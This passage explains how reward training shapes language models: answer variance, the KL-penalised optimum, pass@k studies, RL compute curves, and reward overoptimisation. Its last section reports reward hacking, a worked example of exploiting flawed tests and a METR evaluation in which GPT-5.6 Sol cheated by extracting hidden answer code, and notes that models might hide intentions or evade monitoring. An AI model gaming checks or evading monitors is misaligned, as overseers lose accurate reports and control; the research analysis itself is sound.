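Questions chosen to be hard for one family of models are not necessarily hard for another. TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, was built by selecting questions that GPT-3 models tended to get wrong. Wei and colleagues report that GPT-3 models did no better than chance on it at any size, while the largest Gopher model beat chance by more than 20 percentage points. If larger models do no better than smaller ones on such a test, that may partly reflect how the questions were chosen.

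### Inconsistent answers

A model may answer the same question correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) divides such errors into bias, the error in the model's average answer, and variance, how much its answers differ from that average. The average squared error is bias² plus variance.

Hägele and colleagues use "error-incoherence" to mean the share of a model's error that comes from variance. This share can differ between two models with the same accuracy and total error. For example, two models might each choose the right option, A, 40 per cent of the time. When wrong, the first always chooses B, while the second chooses B, C and D equally often. Both have a total error of 1.2 under the Brier score. The first has a squared bias of 0.72 and a variance of 0.48, so its error-incoherence is 40 per cent. The second has a squared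 bias of 0.48 and a variance of 0.72, so its error-incoherence is 60 per cent.

Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on MMLU at every level of difficulty, as estimated from the length of the largest model's reasoning. On easy questions, variance also made up a smaller share of the larger models' errors. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with model size, though this trend was noisy.

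A model can become more consistent even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. If squared bias falls from 0.6 to 0.2 and variance from 0.4 to 0.3, the answers vary less, but variance rises from 40 to 60 per cent of the error. This is roughly what happened on the hardest questions, where variance fell more slowly than bias. The same thing happened when the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, as if they learned the goal sooner than they learned to follow a steady path towards it.

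Reasoning length predicted inconsistency better than model size did. Hägele and colleagues also tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, which were leading models in 2025. Errors were less consistent on questions that took longer, but those questions were also harder, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were about as accurate as shorter ones, but their errors were much less consistent. This doesn't prove that extra reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may reason for longer when it has already gone wrong. Telling models to reason for longer slightly reduced the share of error that came from variance in most of them.

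Models therefore become more consistent between attempts as they grow, but only slowly on hard questions. Some inconsistency may never disappear in a model that has only been pretrained, because even a perfect predictor that samples its answers would reproduce errors as often as they occur in the training text.

Averaging several attempts reduces variance much faster than scaling does. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the probabilities from E attempts by o4-mini, bias stayed the same and variance fell as 1/E, reaching about a thirtieth of its original size with 32 attempts. This works for exam questions, which a model can safely attempt many times. It is often impractical for a model that acts in the world, because a mistaken payment or a deleted file may be impossible to undo.

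## What changes when models are trained on reward

Averaging many attempts makes answers more consistent. To make the first attempt more likely to be right, a developer can instead train the model on the results of its attempts, which is called reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, each answer receives a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as running a program's tests, or from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer.

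Training on reward replaces the objective of predicting text with the objective of maximising expected reward. A perfect next-token predictor gives each answer the probability with which it occurs in text. Under reward training, an answer's frequency in text matters only through the model that training starts from. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from that starting model.

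### The optimum under reward

Write π₀(y) for the starting model's probability of answer y, π(y) for the trained model's, and r(y) for the reward. The quantity to maximise is

Σ π(y) r(y) − b Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π₀(y))

The first sum is the expected reward, and the second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the trained model from the starting one. The constant b, which has nothing to do with the exponent b in the scaling law, sets the strength of the penalty. As *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) explains, the best possible model is

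π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/b) over all answers, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives line by line, rewrites the objective as b ln Z minus b times the divergence of π from π*. Training cannot change b ln Z, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. According to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026), the formula is the same for human preferences and automatic checks.

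Suppose b is 0.1 and the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else. The right answer's starting probability is then multiplied by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,026. If it starts at 0.001, its weight is 22.03, compared with 0.999 for all the wrong answers together, so its final probability is 22.03/23.03, or about 96 per cent. If it starts at one in a billion, its weight is about 0.00002 and its final probability is about 0.002 per cent. The table gives the final probability for other cases.

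| Starting probability | b = 0.2 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 94% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 2.2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000015% | 0.002% | 33% |

Pretraining can therefore greatly affect the result of reward training even where it barely changes the average loss. If a larger model raises the probability of a rare proof from one in a million to one in a thousand, the loss on web text hardly changes, but with b = 0.1 the proof's probability after reward training rises from 2 per cent to 96 per cent.

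Reward can also correct popular errors that next-token training reproduces. If 90 per cent of texts give the wrong answer to a question and the starting model matches that proportion, a reward for correctness raises the probability of the right answer from 10 per cent to 99.96 per cent. This works only if whoever sets the reward knows the right answer. A reward that gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages guessing, as ordinary test grading does.

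The penalty does little to preserve variety. The optimum keeps every right answer, since it multiplies the probabilities of all equally rewarded answers by the same factor, but the penalty is small if training drops one. If a model starts with two equally likely answers and drops one, the divergence is ln 2, so at b = 0.1 the penalty is 0.07, compared with a reward of 1. In next-token training, a model that gave zero probability to an answer that makes up half the text would have an infinite loss.

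### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the best model but doesn't show whether training will reach it. Training can only reward answers that the model writes. In a common method, the model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training raises the probability of those that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of those that score below it. If right answers score 1, wrong answers score 0, and 4 out of 16 are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above it and each wrong one is 0.25 below. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that if all the answers in a group have the same reward, the problem contributes nothing to the gradient.

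With 16 answers per group, a model with a success rate of 0.001 produces at least one right answer in about 1.6 per cent of groups. Learning is slow at that rate, but a long run will succeed. With a success rate of one in a billion, the first right answer would take about 60 million groups on average. Limited sampling therefore makes very rare answers even harder to reach than the formula implies.

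Training over many rounds can make rare answers easier to reach. Each round starts from the model that the last one produced. Khatri's group also left out the penalty, as several large training runs have done. If a problem takes five steps and the model gets each right one time in 60, it solves the whole problem about once in 800 million attempts. But if other problems in the training set need only one of these steps, the model will solve those about once in 60 attempts, often enough that it can improve. Once its success rate on each step reaches 90 per cent, it solves the five-step problem 59 per cent of the time. The formula would have ruled this out at b = 0.1, because it uses only the five-step answer's starting probability, which it holds fixed.

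### Whether training adds abilities or reliability

The best-known evidence that reward training adds nothing new comes from pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the starting models caught up and overtook them. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

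An example with two problems shows how this can happen. The starting model solves one problem in 30 per cent of attempts and the other in 2 per cent. After training, it solves the first in 90 per cent of attempts and never solves the second. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 16 to 45 per cent, but the average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from over 99 per cent to 50 per cent.

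With hundreds of attempts, a model might reach the right final answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning on the hardest problems each model had solved. On school mathematics problems, the starting model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. They also found that the starting model gave high probability to the trained model's solutions. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model solved more problems than its starting model at every number of attempts.

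Other studies found similar patterns. In *The Invisible Leash?* (2025), Wu, Xuan and colleagues report that more questions had a verified solution only before training than only after it. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model at first got wrong but got right after training. The model had solved all 29 before this training when allowed up to 64 attempts at each. In *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter model raised success on one attempt by 2.1 percentage points but lowered success over 64 attempts from 66.7 to 63.3 per cent. That fall is weak evidence because it would amount to one problem on a 30-problem test.

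By contrast, ProRL (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps, and Khatri and colleagues report that this longer training uncovered solution strategies beyond the starting model's abilities. The study of the 29 problems also found that reasoning improved modestly when training continued for 2,000 steps past an apparent plateau. Accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent even when the researchers ignored formatting, which had accounted for most of the early gains.

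*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) helps to reconcile these results by tracking individual problems. During ordinary training, some problems that the starting model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable. More problems stopped being solvable, so the total number of solvable problems fell, which hid the gains.

Even these gains need not be new abilities in the strict sense. A model with a success rate of 0.1 per cent will fail all 256 attempts 77 per cent of the time, and the formula allows training to raise that rate to 96 per cent. For a user with one attempt, that rise is effectively a new ability. No practical number of attempts can distinguish a solution that the starting model could never produce from one that it produces once in a billion. Yue's results are therefore better evidence that training loses some solutions than that it can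 never find new ones.

### How training loses some solutions and gains others

The optimum raises the probability of every right answer to a training problem, so it doesn't explain the losses. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trace the losses to how a change on one problem carries over to others. They treat each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution, and derive how training changes the choice of strategy on a new problem. In their idealised model, the change carries over in proportion to how similarly the network processes the two problems.

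Suppose training multiplies the odds of using binary search (finding an item by repeatedly halving a list) rather than direct comparison by 100. On a new problem with a similarity of 0.5, the odds are multiplied by 100^0.5, or 10. If the starting model used direct comparison on the new problem 20 per cent of the time and binary search the rest, the trained model will use direct comparison only 2.4 per cent of the time. This shift hurts if the problem needs direct comparison and helps if it needs binary search, so training can widen or narrow the range of solvable problems without creating any strategies.

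For each of 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies in 16 answers from a 14-billion-parameter model before mathematics training with those in 16 answers after it. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 per cent of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the starting model's 16. On one programming question, all 16 original answers compared pairs directly, while 11 of the 16 later ones used binary search. Some of the missing strategies were probably just rare before training, since a strategy that the model uses 5 per cent of the time has a 44 per cent chance of not appearing in 16 answers.

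Whether training widened the range of problems a model could solve depended on the test, the training data and the starting model. On BoxNet, a task that the starting model rarely solved, training raised success on one attempt from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and success over 1,024 attempts from 34 to 51 per cent. On most mathematics tests, the same kind of training raised success on one attempt but lowered it over 1,024 attempts. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the training set reversed the change on a programming test. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the dispute, concludes that the outcome depends on how close the task is to what the model can already do.

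Most of these experiments used models with no more than 32 billion parameters and far less training than leading models receive. They don't show how much of GPT-6 Astra's success at unfamiliar games came from reward training.

### Learning to combine skills

The five-step example assumed that a model that gets better at single steps will also get better at combining them. *OMEGA* (2025) tested this by training models on pairs of mathematical skills separately, then giving them problems that needed both. The models often exceeded 69 per cent accuracy on the separate skills but mostly failed on the combined problems. On problems that needed a different strategy from the training problems, accuracy stayed near zero in most cases. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improved the separate skills more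 than training on the separate skills improved the combined tasks.

This agrees with Redhardt's finding that networks need to train on enough different combinations, but training on combined problems may not be enough either. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested reward training on chains of three to five arithmetic problems, where each result feeds into the next. It worked well if the model had first trained on worked examples with two problems. Without these examples, it brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. One likely reason is that a model that never completes a chain never earns a reward.

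The result conflicts with a 2025 study, discussed in *Select and Improve*, in which reward training taught a model to combine skills it already had. To learn this, a model might need only a small starting ability to combine skills, which some pretrained models have and others lack. That would fit both results, though neither experiment was designed to test it.

### How reward grows with compute

Khatri and colleagues spent over 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI processor) measuring how reward training improves with compute, mostly on mathematics problems. They fitted the share of right answers on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

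pass rate = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^s)

C is the compute spent on reward training, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and s is the steepness of the curve. With s = 2, close to the value for the best method in one comparison, the model has made 10 per cent of the gain when C is a third of M, 90 per cent when C is three times M and 99 per cent when C is ten times M.

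The longest run used 100,000 GPU-hours to train an 8-billion-parameter model. A curve fitted to the first half predicted the second half closely, with a ceiling of 64.5 per cent. A power law fitted to the same data predicted a ceiling of 100 per cent, or 74 per cent when more of the early training was left out.

Reward training scales differently from pretraining partly because the two are measured differently. A pass rate must stay between 0 and 1, while the loss has no upper limit. When compute C is far above M, the S-curve is approximately the ceiling minus a constant times C^−s, which is a power law plus a constant, like the scaling law for loss. Both curves level off, but reward training gets close to its limit within the range of compute that researchers can test.

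The Chinchilla curve also differs from Khatri's in that the model and its training text grow with compute. Khatri's curve tracks a single model over repeated passes through about 53,000 problems. A language model of fixed size would level off in pretraining too. When Khatri's group used a larger mixture-of-experts model, the ceiling was much higher, and the larger model passed the smaller one's performance with a sixth of the reward-training compute.

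Reward training also slows when a model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the variance of its rewards is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half the attempts succeed but only about 0.01 when 1 or 99 per cent do. Problems that the model always solves or always fails provide no training signal, so accuracy can stop improving well short of 100 per cent.

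The ceiling depends on the training method, so it is not simply the limit of what the model can do. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Larger batches and longer answers also raised it, while many other changes mainly affected how fast the model approached it. Methods that were ahead early in training sometimes had lower ceilings.

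Cheng and colleagues also tested predictions on other kinds of task. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 steps of training, both against the logarithm of compute, then continued training to step 350. The two fits were nearly identical up to step 200. After that, the model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for programming and planning, so a smooth curve on the training subject doesn't guarantee a smooth curve on other subjects.

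Reward training has also weakened the relationship between total training compute and performance. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. For most language models until 2024, developers used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. New methods for training reasoning models let them cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of further training could match one with $200 million of pretraining.

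Epoch AI stresses that these figures are rough and vary by test. The comparison covers only the final training run, and OpenAI probably used more compute on GPT-5 if experiments are included. Epoch AI also thinks competition left OpenAI too little time to apply the new methods to a larger model, and expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. The episode shows that a little compute used on a new objective can improve a model more than a lot used on the old one, but not that pretraining had stopped helping.

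### When a higher reward makes answers worse

All this assumes that the reward measures what the developer wants. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, tested what happens when it does so imperfectly. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels, then trained a language model on the smaller models' scores. They could then compare these scores, the proxy reward, with the large model's scores, which they treated as the true reward.

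The proxy reward kept rising, while the true reward rose, peaked and then fell. If d is the square root of the divergence from the starting model, the true reward followed

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, which takes the highest-scoring of n answers

The constants α and β depend on the method and the reward model. If α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n, the true reward peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers would lower the true reward to 1.16, even though the chosen answer would have a higher proxy score. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 answers and then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

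Random errors in the proxy explain part of the gap. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent noise, and the two are normally distributed with equal variance, only half of any gain in proxy reward is real. But the true reward would then still rise, just more slowly, so such noise can't explain why it falls. The reward model must also make errors that grow as training moves towards unusual answers.

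Larger reward models and more comparisons raised the peak in true reward. Making the language model larger did not solve the problem. A 6-billion-parameter model started with better answers than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting model, with almost the same gap between proxy and true reward. Penalising this divergence didn't improve the true reward at a given divergence either. The penalty acted much like stopping the training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

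Some methods train directly on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) develops the theory by treating the amount of preference data and the distance from the starting model as separate limits.

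### Passing the test without doing the task

Automatic checks avoid the errors of a reward model but can have flaws of their own. Suppose a model starts with a probability of 1 in 10,000 of solving a programming task properly and 1 in 1,000 of exploiting a flaw in the tests. Both earn a reward of 1. At the optimum with b = 0.1, the model exploits the flaw 87 per cent of the time and solves the task 9 per cent of the time, so its success rate as measured by the reward is 96 per cent. More training brings the model closer to this optimum, and only a better check would change the optimum.

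Tests of finished models can have the same kind of flaw. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts attempts that involve cheating.

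| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure, but it does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measure of the model's abilities. Counting cheating as failure may understate those abilities, because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating, while counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do.

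METR does not say that reward training caused the cheating, and notes that the wording of its tasks and prompts may have affected how often it happened. But we would expect this behaviour from a model that has earned rewards by passing flawed tests. Penalising detected cheating could help, but it would also reward cheating that escapes detection. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's decision not to train on the model's written reasoning, which makes the model less likely to hide its intentions there. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade monitoring.
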